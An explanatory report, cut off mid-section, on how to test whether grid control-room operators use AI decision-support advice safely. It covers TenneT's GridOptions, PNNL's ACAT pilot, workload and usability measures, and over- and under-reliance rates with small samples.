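# Testing AI decision support for grid control rooms when expert operators are not available

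## What do grid operators decide, and what does AI advise them on?

A transmission system operator (TSO) is the company that runs a region's high-voltage grid, which carries electricity through lines, transformers and substations from power stations, wind farms and solar parks to the local networks that serve homes and factories. The operators are the people on shift in its control room, who monitor the grid around the clock, keep the flow on every line within its limit, and arrange for equipment to go out of service when crews need to work on it. Some TSOs now give them decision support tools, software that analyses the grid or recommends actions but leaves the decision to the operator. Much of this software is called artificial intelligence (AI). TSOs need to know whether operators use its advice well, but operators are few and hard to spare for tests.

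Grid operators are highly trained engineers whose work depends more on judgement than on procedure. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020), written from inside RTE, the French transmission system operator, describes how an operator who sees a problem coming tries out solutions by hand, checks them in a simulator and then acts. The options include changing how lines connect, altering the output of power plants, using batteries and cutting consumption by a few percent. Operators use experience to narrow these options, and one who moves to an unfamiliar part of the grid can need months of study to learn it. The shift to wind and solar power is also making old solutions less dependable, even in parts of the grid that operators know well.

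### Congestion and the N-1 rule

Most of the tools discussed below deal with congestion, which is when a line or transformer carries more power than its limit, or is forecast to. The limit is often thermal, because current heats a line and makes it expand and sag. Past a certain point, automatic protection disconnects the line. Its power then moves at once to neighbouring lines, which may overload in turn, and such a cascade can end in a blackout.

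Operators have to keep the grid safe both now and after the next failure. Under the N-1 rule, the grid must survive the loss of any one element (N stands for the grid with everything in service). Suppose two identical lines run side by side from a windy region to a city, each with a limit of 100 megawatts (MW). If the wind farms send 120 MW, each line carries 60 MW, which is within its limit. But if one line fails, the other has to carry all 120 MW, 20% above its limit. Under the N-1 rule, the pair is therefore congested above 100 MW, half their combined limit. With *n* such lines, the maximum safe transfer is (*n* − 1) × 100 MW.

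An operator who expects 120 MW needs a remedial action, a step that relieves a grid problem. One option is redispatch, which here means taking 20 MW less from the wind farms and 20 MW more from a plant near the city. This works, but the TSO has to pay for it, whereas switching at a substation costs almost nothing. Lines meet in a substation on thick conductors called busbars. Opening the coupler between two busbars splits one junction into two, which changes how power divides across the surrounding grid. Switching may move enough power onto a third route to the city, if the region has one, but the wrong switching action may overload other equipment.

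Every action also has a latest useful start time, which Mussi, Metelli and colleagues call the "last time to decide" in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*. It is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. Suppose protection equipment will disconnect an overloaded line at 14:20. An operator can begin a five-minute switching action as late as 14:15, but a power plant that takes three hours to start must be ordered to start by 11:20.

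### From the day before to real time

Work on congestion therefore starts long before the power flows. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, asked operators to think aloud during two sessions in the control room of TenneT, the Dutch transmission system operator. The operators' decisions depended strongly on how predictable the situation was and how much time remained. As real time approaches, forecasts improve but operators have less time to decide.

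The day before, one weather forecast might put the transfer on the two lines at 80 MW and another at 140 MW. It is too early to commit to a plan, so the operator explores which forecasts lead to congestion, where it appears, and whether one remedy would work for several forecasts. During the day (the intraday timeframe), the range may have narrowed to between 110 and 130 MW. The operator can now prepare a light plan to adopt first and a heavier one to hold in reserve, weighing cost against risk. In real time, the transfer is 120 MW and a line has just failed. The problem is clear, and the operator needs a single workable plan within minutes.

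The boundaries are loose in practice (TenneT's intraday process begins the evening before), and two sessions at one company are limited evidence for the details, but the general pattern is hard to dispute. It matters for testing because sensible use of a tool in an unhurried evening study is weak evidence of how operators would use it three minutes after an outage.

### How a recommendation reaches the operator

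TenneT's GridOptions is one of the first AI-based decision support tools that a TSO has put into a control room. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, December 2024) describes the first version in enough detail to follow a recommendation from beginning to end. That version covered a part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid where the number of solar parks had grown sharply. The only remedial actions it considered were switching actions at nine substations.

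The software starts with a model of the grid and a forecast of what generators will feed in and customers will draw at each time step of the next day. It computes the power flows for every permitted arrangement of the substations, first with all elements in service and then with each one lost in turn. TenneT's grid section had nine substations, and at most three couplers could be open at once. If each substation had one coupler and ten ways to divide its lines when that coupler is open, the software would have to check 87,691 arrangements at every time step, even without the outage cases. To handle this many, it uses a simplified, linear version of the power-flow equations. According to NESO's *Network Topology Optimisation*, a 2025 review by the company that runs Britain's electricity system, this approximation typically comes within 1–2% of the full calculation, though errors can reach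 about 25%.

A filter then keeps the arrangements that stay within limits for many hours on end, and from these the software builds strategies. A strategy is a schedule for the whole day, stating which arrangement applies at each time step. Five objectives count towards its score:

- low loading with everything in service
- low loading after the loss of any one element
- few moments at which anyone has to switch
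- few open couplers
- small changes from one arrangement to the next

The objectives conflict, so no schedule is best on all of them. Each schedule gets a score of *w*₁*c*₁ + … + *w*₅*c*₅, added up over the day, where each *c* measures how badly the schedule does on one objective and each *w* is the weight, or importance, given to that objective. The software draws many random sets of weights and finds the schedules with the lowest scores under each set. It groups these schedules by the substations they affect and picks a few from each group, which leaves about 20 to 30 strategies for the day. Only these go through the full power-flow calculation, in the same commercial simulator that TenneT uses in its daily operations.

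The operator sees the strategies in a table. For each strategy, it shows the highest loading on any line, the number of substations to switch and the number of open couplers in each hour, with values past a warning threshold in yellow and red. The operator can sort and filter the strategies, open the detailed results for a particular hour, look at the switch positions in a drawing of the substation, and choose a strategy. The table also includes "do nothing", a default strategy that keeps all couplers closed, which operators prefer when it is feasible. On one example day, a single failure caused overloads in many hours under the default strategy, but in only one time step under an alternative. Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple strategies often cut the loading of congested lines by 10–20%.

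In TenneT's first deployment, the tool checked a fixed shortlist of strategies against each new forecast instead of running the entire search every day. That search took too long, and unfamiliar strategies each evening could have overwhelmed operators, who have to understand a strategy thoroughly before they can apply it. The developers planned to revise the shortlist with the operators, perhaps once a month.

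GridOptions sets out evidence for and against several strategies, rather than giving the operator a single recommendation to accept or reject, such as splitting a substation at 08:00. An operator can see, for example, that one strategy removes the overload but needs three switching moments, while another needs only one but leaves a slight overload at noon. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, argue that this draws on the operator's expertise and reduces both over-reliance (accepting advice that is wrong) and under-reliance (rejecting advice that is right). This is plausible, because an operator has to look at the grounds for each option to compare them, but could approve a single recommendation without checking it. However, comparison takes time, which operators may not have in real time. It also gives little protection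 against an error that all the options share. If the underlying forecast is wrong, 30 strategies based on it will all be wrong, and the table will still look normal.

### Assistance and teaming

The GridOptions software analyses and proposes, and the operator decides and acts. The operator's own ideas do not feed back into the software's search. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues call this "AI-assisted full human control" in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*. In their joint mode, the person and the software can both observe, decide and act, and each has to keep track of what the other is doing. The opposite extreme is full AI control, in which a person directs autonomous functions and steps in when they fail.

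Koster and colleagues have sketched a possible future interface for two-way teaming between operators and software on congestion. After an unplanned outage, the operator tells the software to search only one region and finish within five minutes, then picks from the results. With more time, the operator locks in a substation arrangement that already looks good, asks for the best second step, inspects the remaining overload and asks again. Leyli-abadi and colleagues would delay such modes until the current version of GridOptions has proved reliable, robust and explainable enough.

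Teaming would also complicate the testing, because participants who steer the search each receive different advice, which depends partly on their own input. With a one-way tool, an experimenter can show every participant the same recommendation and compare what they do with it.

### Where the tools stand in 2026

Such software is used well beyond one Dutch control room, but mostly in trials or for limited support. NESO and its consultants interviewed six vendors and nine TSOs and found that tools for optimising grid switching were partly developed and in operation at 13 TSOs in Europe, Asia and the United States, with documented savings of up to $100 million. Typically a separate team runs the simulations and advises the operators, who may never use the software themselves. NESO and its consultants judged the user interfaces underdeveloped for control rooms, and found no tool that handled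 thermal, voltage and stability limits together, automatically and at scale.

The label "AI" also covers methods other than machine learning. The first version of GridOptions relied on exhaustive calculation and optimisation, and its developers listed machine learning as a possible way to speed it up. The difference matters little to the operator, because in either case the process behind the recommendation is far too large to check by hand.

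Newer projects do rely on learning. LF Energy's *AINETUS* presents open-source assistant components from a European research project, with RTE and TenneT among the contributors. Its agents learn by trial and error in a simulated grid to recommend switching and redispatch in real time, and the package includes explanations and uncertainty estimates for the operator. The project is at the "sandbox" stage, LF Energy's category for early work. Elia Group, the parent company of the German TSO 50Hertz, has also released ToOp, an open-source tool that computes about a billion power flows per second on graphics chips to suggest switching actions, according to the news site OVR News.

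So far, language models have been applied to grid studies, the analyses that engineers run to see whether the network can withstand a given outage or forecast. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes language-model agents connected to RTE's simulation software. An engineer types a request, one agent proposes a plan, the engineer approves it, and other agents run the steps and summarise the results. The design requires a person to validate critical actions. In early tests, some on grid models the size of RTE's real grid, an agent completed an N-1 analysis from loading the network to retrieving the violations. RTE had not put the system into operation by mid-2026.

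In the United States, ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) proposes machine-learning tools that would give Texas operators recommendations in real time. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding similar tools. PJM, which runs the largest grid in the eastern United States, already uses AI to review applications from new power plants. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (2026), PJM's chief strategy officer, Khan, ruled out autonomous operation and wrote that the operator's discretion matters more than ever. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that uneven outputs, and outputs that nobody can audit, are holding back wider use among utilities.

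If the operator keeps the final decision, the outcome depends heavily on how they treat the advice, and even a technically sound tool can do harm. An operator may approve its recommendation when the forecast is badly off, or dismiss it when it is right. Marot and colleagues feared that operators would gradually come to rely on persuasive recommendations and lose the knowledge of the grid they need when the software fails. Testing for these problems requires giving people who use the tool a mix of good and bad advice and watching what they do. Viebahn and colleagues' 2025 evaluation of GridOptions included all eight of its users, all senior operators, but none of the test situations contained poor advice.

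## What must a test measure to show that operators use AI advice safely?

The GridOptions evaluation included no poor advice, so it could test usability but not whether the operators would catch a mistake. Usability is how effectively, efficiently and comfortably the intended users can do their tasks with a tool. Safe use means that people accept sound advice, catch unsound advice and recover from errors before harm follows.

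A tool can do well on usability even if operators don't use its advice safely. Suppose it recommends splitting a substation at 08:00. The operator likes the tool, and its clear display helps them understand the recommendation immediately and approve it within ten seconds. But the forecast put wind output 40 MW too low, and the split overloads a neighbouring line.

Usability includes effectiveness, and an operator who overloads a line has not been effective. But a usability test can reveal this failure only if some of the advice is wrong and someone checks the results against the state of the grid. If all the advice is right, a person who approves everything without reading it gets a perfect score for effectiveness.

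### The System Usability Scale

The best-known usability questionnaire is the System Usability Scale (SUS). In *SUS: A Retrospective* (2013), Brooke recounts creating it in the 1980s to compare versions of office software at a computer manufacturer. People rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Odd-numbered statements are favourable (for example, that the person would like to use the system frequently), and even-numbered ones are unfavourable. Each favourable statement contributes its rating minus 1, and each unfavourable one contributes 5 minus its rating. Multiplying the sum by 2.5 gives a score from 0 to 100.

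Someone who gives 4 to every favourable statement and 2 to every unfavourable one earns 3 points on each of the ten statements, so the score is 30 × 2.5 = 75. That is moderately above the average across many products, which is about 68, but it does not mean that the tool is 75% usable.

The System Usability Scale (SUS) score is quick to collect and fairly stable with 8 to 12 people, which suits a control room that can spare only a few. HRI Scale Database's *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025) notes that the original 1996 paper reported no test of reliability or validity, but later researchers have largely supplied this evidence. For example, SUS scores correlate at 0.79 with those from a longer usability questionnaire.

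None of the ten SUS statements is about whether the system's output is correct. One is about how confident the person felt, and someone who has accepted bad advice without noticing may feel very confident. Brooke acknowledges that SUS scores correlate only modestly with task performance and do not show what is wrong with a system. He also describes research in which people who had seen a system for five or six seconds gave it much the same score as people who had used it for a long time. Nobody can judge grid advice in five seconds, so the score probably depends heavily on first impressions.

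Brooke's earlier research was on displays for diagnosing faults in industrial plants. He measured whether people reached the right conclusion with little effort and few mistakes, because safety depended on it, and he paid little attention to their opinions. Users' opinions became important when he moved to office software, where a reputation for being difficult could hurt sales. A grid control room is much more like an industrial plant than an office.

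### Workload

Workload is the mental and physical demand a task places on a person. It depends on the person as well as the task, since a practised operator has more capacity to spare than a newcomer. Testers measure it because a tool meant to help may add work, especially when operators must interpret its advice during an emergency.

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) covers six sources of load: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and the person's view of their own performance. After a task, the person rates each source from 0 to 100 by marking a line divided into 20 intervals. The performance line runs from good to poor, so a higher rating always means more load. For each of the 15 possible pairs of sources, the person then picks the one that contributed more to the workload. The number of times they pick a source, from 0 to 5, is its weight. The overall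 score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15.

| Source of load | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Mental demand | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Own performance | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Frustration | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **285** | **15** | **960** |

In this invented case the weighted score is 960 ÷ 15 = 64. Many researchers skip the weights and take the plain average, which here is 285 ÷ 6 = 47.5, so two studies that both report "the NASA-TLX score" may not be comparable. *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* argues that neither way of combining the six ratings is mathematically meaningful. Reporting the six ratings separately is safer and also shows where the load comes from.

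An experimenter using the index need not interrupt an operator in the middle of an outage. According to NASA's manual, people in two simulator studies could rate their workload afterwards, while watching a replay, with little loss of information.

A person using the Modified Cooper-Harper scale works through a short decision tree to give a task a single rating from 1 to 10. The scale is adapted from one that Cooper and Harper devised in 1969 for test pilots to rate how an aircraft handled. If the task was impossible, the person rates it 10. If it was possible but the errors were not small, the person chooses 7, 8 or 9. If the errors were small, the person chooses 4, 5 or 6 when the effort was too high, and 1, 2 or 3 when it was acceptable. *Modified Cooper-Harper Scale (MCH)* labels level 1 "minimal effort" and level 5 "high effort".

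In *Decision Tree Rating Scales for Workload Estimation*, Wierwille, Skipper and Rieger compared six versions of the scale in two flight-simulator experiments with 36 pilots. One experiment varied how often the pilots had to respond to radio calls, and the other varied the difficulty of navigation problems. Only the ten-point scale and its computerised version detected the changes in both experiments. This is good evidence that the ten-point scale detects differences in load, although only six pilots used each version. But its single number does not show where the load comes from. The tree also relies on people to know about their own errors, so an operator who has unknowingly approved a harmful switching action may well report small errors and acceptable effort, and so receive a rating of 2.

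### Heart rate variability

Heart rate variability is a workload measure that does not depend on what people report. The time between heartbeats changes slightly from beat to beat, and it tends to change less when mental workload is high. A chest strap records the beats, and software computes the variation. One standard measure, called RMSSD, takes the difference between each interval and the next, squares these differences, averages them and takes the square root. Intervals of 800, 850, 790 and 840 milliseconds give about 54 milliseconds. Intervals of 800, 810, 795 and 805 give about 12, which suggests a higher load. (A real recording needs far more beats than this.)

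The strap does not show why the variation fell, since talking, moving around and worry about being watched can all affect the heart. A short task may also end before the strap has collected enough data. AI4REALNET, a research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic, offers software that estimates an operator's stress and cognitive performance from an electrocardiogram, so that an AI system can adjust how much it does on its own. The project's description of the software includes no accuracy figures, so a tester cannot treat the estimates as measurements.

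Heart data and questionnaires can also disagree about workload. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022) describes a pilot study in a replica control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the US. One expert participant dealt with seven simulated grid problems, with and without recommendations from the ACAT neural network. In three scenarios, the heart data suggested a higher workload with ACAT, but ratings on the NASA-TLX questionnaire hardly changed overall. In another, the participant reported more mental demand, time pressure and effort with ACAT, but the heart data suggested a slightly lower workload.

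Data from one participant cannot show which measure is better, but disagreement between measures is typical of the field. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, found no agreed definition of mental workload. In their own experiment on computer tasks, they found little evidence that the NASA-TLX agreed with a newer questionnaire or detected the differences designers care about. Workload measures often do not rise and fall together, as they should if they all reflected a single quantity, so a tester should report each by name and not treat one as a replacement for another.

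Even a perfect workload measure would not show why workload fell. The tool may have taken over tedious calculation, or the operator may have stopped checking its advice, and the operator may feel equally relaxed in either case.

### Situation awareness

An operator needs situation awareness to catch bad advice, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Testers can measure this awareness by asking people to rate their own or by asking them questions with checkable answers.

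A common self-rating method, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, uses ten ratings from 1 to 7, grouped into the demands of the situation (*D*), the attention the person could supply (*S*) and the person's understanding (*U*). The score is *U* − (*D* − *S*). People cannot report a problem they have not noticed, so an operator who has overlooked a developing overload will probably rate the demands as low and their own understanding as high, and both ratings raise the score.

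In a probe-based test, the experimenter asks the operator questions, either while the simulation runs or during a pause, and compares the answers with what was actually happening. The questions might include which line is the most heavily loaded now, which line would overload if a particular transformer failed, and whether the problem will be worse at noon. The score is usually the share of correct answers. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes a looser version that PNNL used in simulator training with operators from four utilities. A trainer asked open questions about perception, understanding and prediction, then rated the answers from 1 (incomplete awareness) to 5 (complete awareness). Open questions allow richer answers, but the score depends on the trainer's judgement.

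A probe question about a transformer may prompt the operator to look at it. Probes also don't measure what operators do with what they know. Fallon found that situation awareness alone did not capture how the operators thought, because they moved quickly from working out what was happening to deciding what to do about it. An operator who scores well knows enough to catch a bad recommendation but may still approve it.

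### Counting what people accept and reject

The direct way to measure safe use is to give people a mix of right and wrong advice and record whether they accept or reject each recommendation, which gives four possible results.

| | The person accepts | The person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Error caught |

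The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the person accepts, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right recommendations that the person rejects. The two rates have different denominators, so one can't be calculated from the other. The PNNL study uses the terms "misuse" and "disuse" for much the same failures.

Suppose two people each receive 40 recommendations, of which 30 are right and 10 are wrong. Assume that rejecting wrong advice leads to a right action and rejecting right advice leads to a wrong one.

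| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 27 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Under-reliance rate | 10% | 3.3% |
| Over-reliance rate | 40% | 80% |
| Correct outcomes | 33 of 40 (82.5%) | 31 of 40 (77.5%) |

A scores higher in this test, but the result depends on the experimenter making a quarter of the advice wrong. If only 2% of the advice is wrong in real operation and both people keep the same habits, A's share of correct outcomes is 0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 60%, or about 89%. B's is 0.98 × 96.7% + 0.02 × 20%, or about 95%. B now scores higher, although B still misses twice as many errors as A. Their scores are equal when one recommendation in seven is wrong.

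A single accuracy figure is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the advice is wrong as often in the test as in the control room. Testers should report over-reliance and under-reliance separately and weight them by their consequences. If *p* is the share of advice that is wrong, *O* and *U* are the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance, and *c*ₒ and *c*ᵤ are the harm from one failure of each kind, the expected harm per recommendation is *p* × *O* × *c*ₒ + (1 − *p*) × *U* × *c*ᵤ.

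If 2% of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, A accepts 8 wrong ones and rejects 98 right ones, while B accepts 16 wrong ones and rejects about 33 right ones. If accepting a wrong recommendation does 20 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, A's total is 8 × 20 + 98 = 258 units of harm and B's is 16 × 20 + 33 = 353. A is the safer user whenever the ratio is above about 8. On a grid, the ratio seems likely to be higher than that when a wrong switching action could start a cascade and a needless rejection only means paying for some redispatch. It would be lower if the rejected advice were the only workable action left. The ratio therefore depends on the scenario, and someone who knows the grid has to set it before the test.

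### Complications in the count

A test should score the final state of the grid as well as whether the operator accepted the advice. Grid problems often have several solutions, so an operator who rejects good advice may still find an action that works just as well. Rejecting bad advice is also no guarantee of a good result, because the operator may then do something worse. The PNNL researchers used a "system penalty", which adds up how far each piece of equipment is outside its limits, and an "action penalty" for how much the participant changed the grid. They also timed each solution. With a tool like GridOptions, where the operator picks a strategy from a table, scoring the result of that strategy is more practical than counting acceptances.

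The pilot also shows why such checks cannot be left to the participant. In one scenario with ACAT available, the participant found a complete solution in the trial window but then carried out a shorter version on the simulated live grid, confident that it would be enough. The shorter version left equipment outside its limits, yet he gave his own performance the highest possible rating, as he did in every scenario.

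Small samples also make the results uncertain. With only ten wrong recommendations each, the 95% confidence interval for over-reliance runs from about 17% to 69% for A and from 49% to 94% for B, so the apparent doubling could be chance. At a realistic error rate of 2%, an experimenter would need to show one person 500 recommendations to include ten wrong ones, so in practice tests need a much higher error rate than real operation. A tester can correct the arithmetic for this, as above, but cannot be sure that people behave the same way at the higher rate. People who meet an error every few minutes probably check more carefully than operators who have had months of good advice.

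Some errors are also impossible for operators to catch. Vogl, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *A Case for a Measurement of Incremental Workload*, describe an old distinction between tasks limited by a person's mental resources and those limited by the data. Trying harder helps someone remember nine digits but not read a blurred letter on an eye chart. If a faulty forecast feeds every screen in the control room, an operator who accepts the resulting advice has not been careless, because nothing on the screens contradicts it. The over-reliance rate reflects an operator's judgement only if evidence against the advice was available, so the tester should be able to name the display that would have exposed each planted error.

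Safe use also includes recovering from mistakes, which a count of acceptances doesn't measure. The tester can record when the operator notices a wrong action and when they correct it, and compare these times with the last moment a correction would still work. Two operators might accept the same bad advice, with one noticing the mistake at 14:12 and the other at 14:17. If switching has to begin by 14:15, only the first can still undo it.

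### Tracing how the operator checked

One person can reject a recommendation after checking the voltages, while another rejects it out of habit. A record of which displays each person opened helps to distinguish the two cases. In April 2026, Fallon presented two scores that PNNL plans to use in critical-thinking training for operators. Both scores compare the displays an operator opens after an event with a baseline sequence that represents the best workflow.

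Content accuracy is TP ÷ (TP + FP + FN). TP (true positives) is the number of steps that appear in both the operator's sequence and the baseline, FP (false positives) is the number of extra steps the operator took, and FN (false negatives) is the number of baseline steps the operator left out. Order accuracy is *L* ÷ TP, where *L* is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in the same order in both sequences, even if other steps come between them.

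Suppose the baseline after a generator failure has five steps: alarms, grid diagram, generation, voltages, outage analysis. An operator opens alarms, generation, grid diagram, voltages and weather. Four steps match, one is extra and one is missing, so content accuracy is 4 ÷ (4 + 1 + 1), or 67%. The operator took two of the four shared steps in reverse order, so the longest series in the right order has three steps (alarms, grid diagram, voltages) and order accuracy is 3 ÷ 4, or 75%.

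The scores are easy to compute and need no questionnaire. But PNNL designed them for training in general and has not yet reported results, and they would need care in a test of AI advice. An operator who follows all five steps and then opens the forecast because the recommendation looks odd scores 5 ÷ 6, or 83%, for content. One who opens the same five displays by rote and approves the bad recommendation scores 100%. The baseline has to include the checks that would expose a planted error, or operators will lose points for making them. Order accuracy can mislead too, because an operator who opens only one of the five displays scores 1 ÷ 1, or 100%. The scores also can't show whether an operator read the displays they opened.

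PNNL also plans to assess whether operators can identify the assumptions behind their conclusions. This would be useful because much bad advice will come from sound calculations that use bad forecasts.

### Stated trust and actual behaviour

Many studies of AI advice ask people how much they trust the tool. The PNNL researchers adapted a questionnaire by Madsen and Gregor, in which people rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements cover five aspects of trust: whether the system seems reliable, competent and understandable, whether the person has faith in it in untested situations, and whether they feel attached to it. Each aspect's score is the average of its ratings. After trials without ACAT, the participant answered a parallel version about the written operating procedures, so the researchers could compare the scores.

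A trust rating is weak evidence of what people will do, because it sums up a general attitude, while safe use depends on separate decisions about particular recommendations. Two people could both rate their trust in the tool at 4 out of 5, although one accepts twice as many wrong recommendations as the other. Their decisions also depend on the circumstances. An operator who trusts the tool but has to verify every switching action can catch errors that a more suspicious colleague lets through three minutes after an outage, with no time to find an alternative. The right level of trust also depends on the tool's accuracy. A rating of 4 may be sensible for a tool that is right 98% of the time and dangerously high for one that is right 75% of the time.

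In the PNNL pilot, the participant rated ACAT about a point lower than the written procedures in most scenarios and, consistent with those ratings, avoided using it in many of them. Yet in two scenarios he solved the problem with smaller changes to the grid when ACAT was available. This does not prove that he relied on a tool he distrusted. He had already solved one of those problems without ACAT, and the published scores cover the time he took, the changes he made and the limits he left exceeded, but not whether he followed each recommendation.

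His answers were more useful for explaining his behaviour. He said he had not used ACAT enough to know how reliable it was. ACAT also identified equipment by number, while operators know substations by name, and it often recommended cutting off customers, which operators treat as a last resort. A developer could act on all of these problems, which a trust score of 2 out of 5 would not have revealed.

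## What can be learned from the few grid experts who can take part?

The ACAT pilot had one participant and the GridOptions evaluation had eight. Even a single expert can expose a serious fault in a tool within an hour, but samples this small can't show that failures are rare, even if every participant performs perfectly.

### Why operators are scarce

A tool for one task in one control room has few users. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or between four and five people working 36 hours each, before holidays, illness and training. GridOptions is for senior operators, who oversee the whole grid and take over difficult congestion problems from the regional operators. Only eight of them used it at the time of the evaluation.

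A TSO can't quickly hire more operators. Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, explains that no outside course teaches the job. TenneT trains its own operators, many of whom worked at substations first. When one of them joins a study, a colleague with the same training has to cover the desk. Koster could not even interview operators in a single sitting and had to ask questions between critical tasks.

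Studies also take a lot of participants' time. The ACAT pilot needed three partial days from its one participant, so the same study with all eight GridOptions users would mean 24 partial-day absences from the roster. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), a shorter paper on the pilot, attributes the small number of participants to this time commitment, COVID restrictions and the critical nature of grid operations. The COVID restrictions have ended, but the other two obstacles are permanent.

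### All eight users of GridOptions

Viebahn and colleagues held every session in TenneT's control room, with one operator at a time. In the first wave, all eight operators filled in a questionnaire about trust and acceptance and did a cognitive walkthrough. In this method, the evaluator splits a realistic task into small steps, lists the correct action for each, and watches whether the person chooses it. The GridOptions walkthrough had 11 sub-tasks, which operators could complete alone, complete with help (a partial success), or fail by giving up or wrongly believing they had finished.

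None of the operators failed, and four completed everything without help. Two others asked a question about the substation drawings, but only near the end, and two needed help more often.

The second wave included three of the eight operators. The researchers chose two who had done very well in the walkthrough, so that unfamiliarity with the tool would not affect the results, and a third who had done less well, to check whether this made a difference. The researchers recorded the three operators as they worked freely through a few broad tasks. The operators then filled in the workload and usability questionnaires.

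From the recordings, the researchers also calculated two new measures of how people interact with the tool. They described the work as a pattern of 20 steps:

- In steps 1–4, the operator decides to analyse the next day's congestion, opens the tool and selects the forecast data.
- In steps 5–10, the operator finds the congested hours and the overloaded equipment.
- In steps 11–20, the operator brings up alternative strategies, compares them, inspects the best one, and opens a substation drawing to see exactly what to switch.

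Each step also has a level of abstraction, ranging from the physical state of the equipment to the operator's view of the whole situation. "Design accuracy" is how closely the operators' pattern matches the one the designers expected. "Consistency across users" is how closely the operators' patterns match each other.

| Measure | Score (0–100, ± standard deviation) | Number of operators |
|---|---|---|
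| Task success in the walkthrough | 90 ± 6.1 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 ± 2.0 | 8 |
| Design accuracy | 100 | 3 |
| Consistency across users | 99.3 | 3 |
| Usability (SUS) | 91.7 ± 0.5 | 3 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 3 |

The most favorable scores come from only three people, two of whom the researchers had picked for their strong performance. Nobody asked the other five operators to rate the tool's usability, so the average for all eight could be anywhere from 34 to 97. If those five had given it a middling score of 70, the average would have been 78. The trust score covers all eight operators and is more moderate. They had little experience with AI tools, were neutral about relying on AI and differed on how much transparency they needed, but were positive about AI's potential to support their work.

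A workload score of zero probably reflects the tasks more than the tool. The three experienced operators worked through a few tasks and faced no emergency, so they had little reason to report any strain. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that a more stressful situation could give a different result. They also offer their scores as a baseline for later versions of the tool, but no later version can improve on a workload of zero.

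The two pattern scores suggest that the interface guided operators through the intended steps. The only deviation was that they sometimes skipped the substation drawing, because they already knew which switches to operate. This is harmless if the tool is right, but if it proposed a switching action slightly different from the one they remembered, they could miss the difference without the drawing. The researchers did not show operators any poor advice, so they could not find out whether skipping the drawing is dangerous. The operators also made too few mistakes for the researchers to judge how well operators recover from them.

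Viebahn was also the lead author of the paper that introduced the tool. Operators may rate a colleague's work more generously than a stranger's, and a study this small can't reliably correct for that.

### One engineer and ACAT

The participant in PNNL's pilot was a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems who had worked for several utilities and had experience of real-time control room operation. He was an expert, but he was not working shifts as an operator, so even this study relied to some extent on a stand-in.

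*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes the design. On the first day, the engineer trained on ACAT and on a standard 118-node test grid that he had not used before. He then worked on seven scenarios (three easy, three medium and one hard), each involving the loss of a line or transformer. In each trial of roughly ten minutes, he had to identify the problem, work out a remedy on a study copy of the grid and carry it out on the simulated live grid. He could consult a paper operations manual throughout. In alternate trials, ACAT's recommendations also appeared as text on a large monitor, and he was free to ignore them. He faced every scenario both with and without ACAT, but never the same one twice in a day.

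ACAT did not measurably improve his performance. Compared with his first attempt without it, he was slower with ACAT in four scenarios and faster in three, and the overall difference in time was not statistically significant. He usually removed all the violations with or without ACAT.

One of the three faster times was zero because the engineer had already met that scenario twice without ACAT and solved it from memory when ACAT was available. With only one participant, researchers can only compare him with himself, and he can't forget a solution. With 20 participants, half could try each scenario with ACAT first and half without it first, so the effects of memory would roughly cancel out.

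The lack of a gain also does not prove that ACAT's advice was useless. Wenskovitch and colleagues attribute it partly to the engineer's tendency to disregard the recommendations. To a large extent, the study measured how he performed without using the advice, even when it was displayed.

In five of the seven scenarios, his average trust in ACAT was between 1.7 and 2.3 out of 5, compared with 3.0 to 3.3 for the written procedures. He also rated how important each aspect of trust was, with averages from 3.0 to 4.0, and his ratings of ACAT were lower than these on every aspect. After the first scenario, he had considered ACAT about as reliable, competent and understandable as the procedures, but these ratings dropped sharply in the second. A study that stopped after one scenario would have made ACAT look much better.

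The engineer found other faults besides the equipment numbers and the frequent advice to cut off customers. ACAT too rarely recommended raising generation, and it never suggested switching lines or starting idle power plants, which are both common remedies. When it did recommend cutting off customers, it left out information an operator would need, such as reactive power output (which affects voltage). The engineer got through every scenario without cutting anyone off. He also reported that interpreting ACAT's advice took longer than carrying out a solution without it, which is a serious defect because the tool is meant to save time in emergencies.

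### What eight clean results can show

Suppose eight operators each receive one wrong recommendation, and all eight reject it. The observed over-reliance rate is 0%, but the true rate could be much higher.

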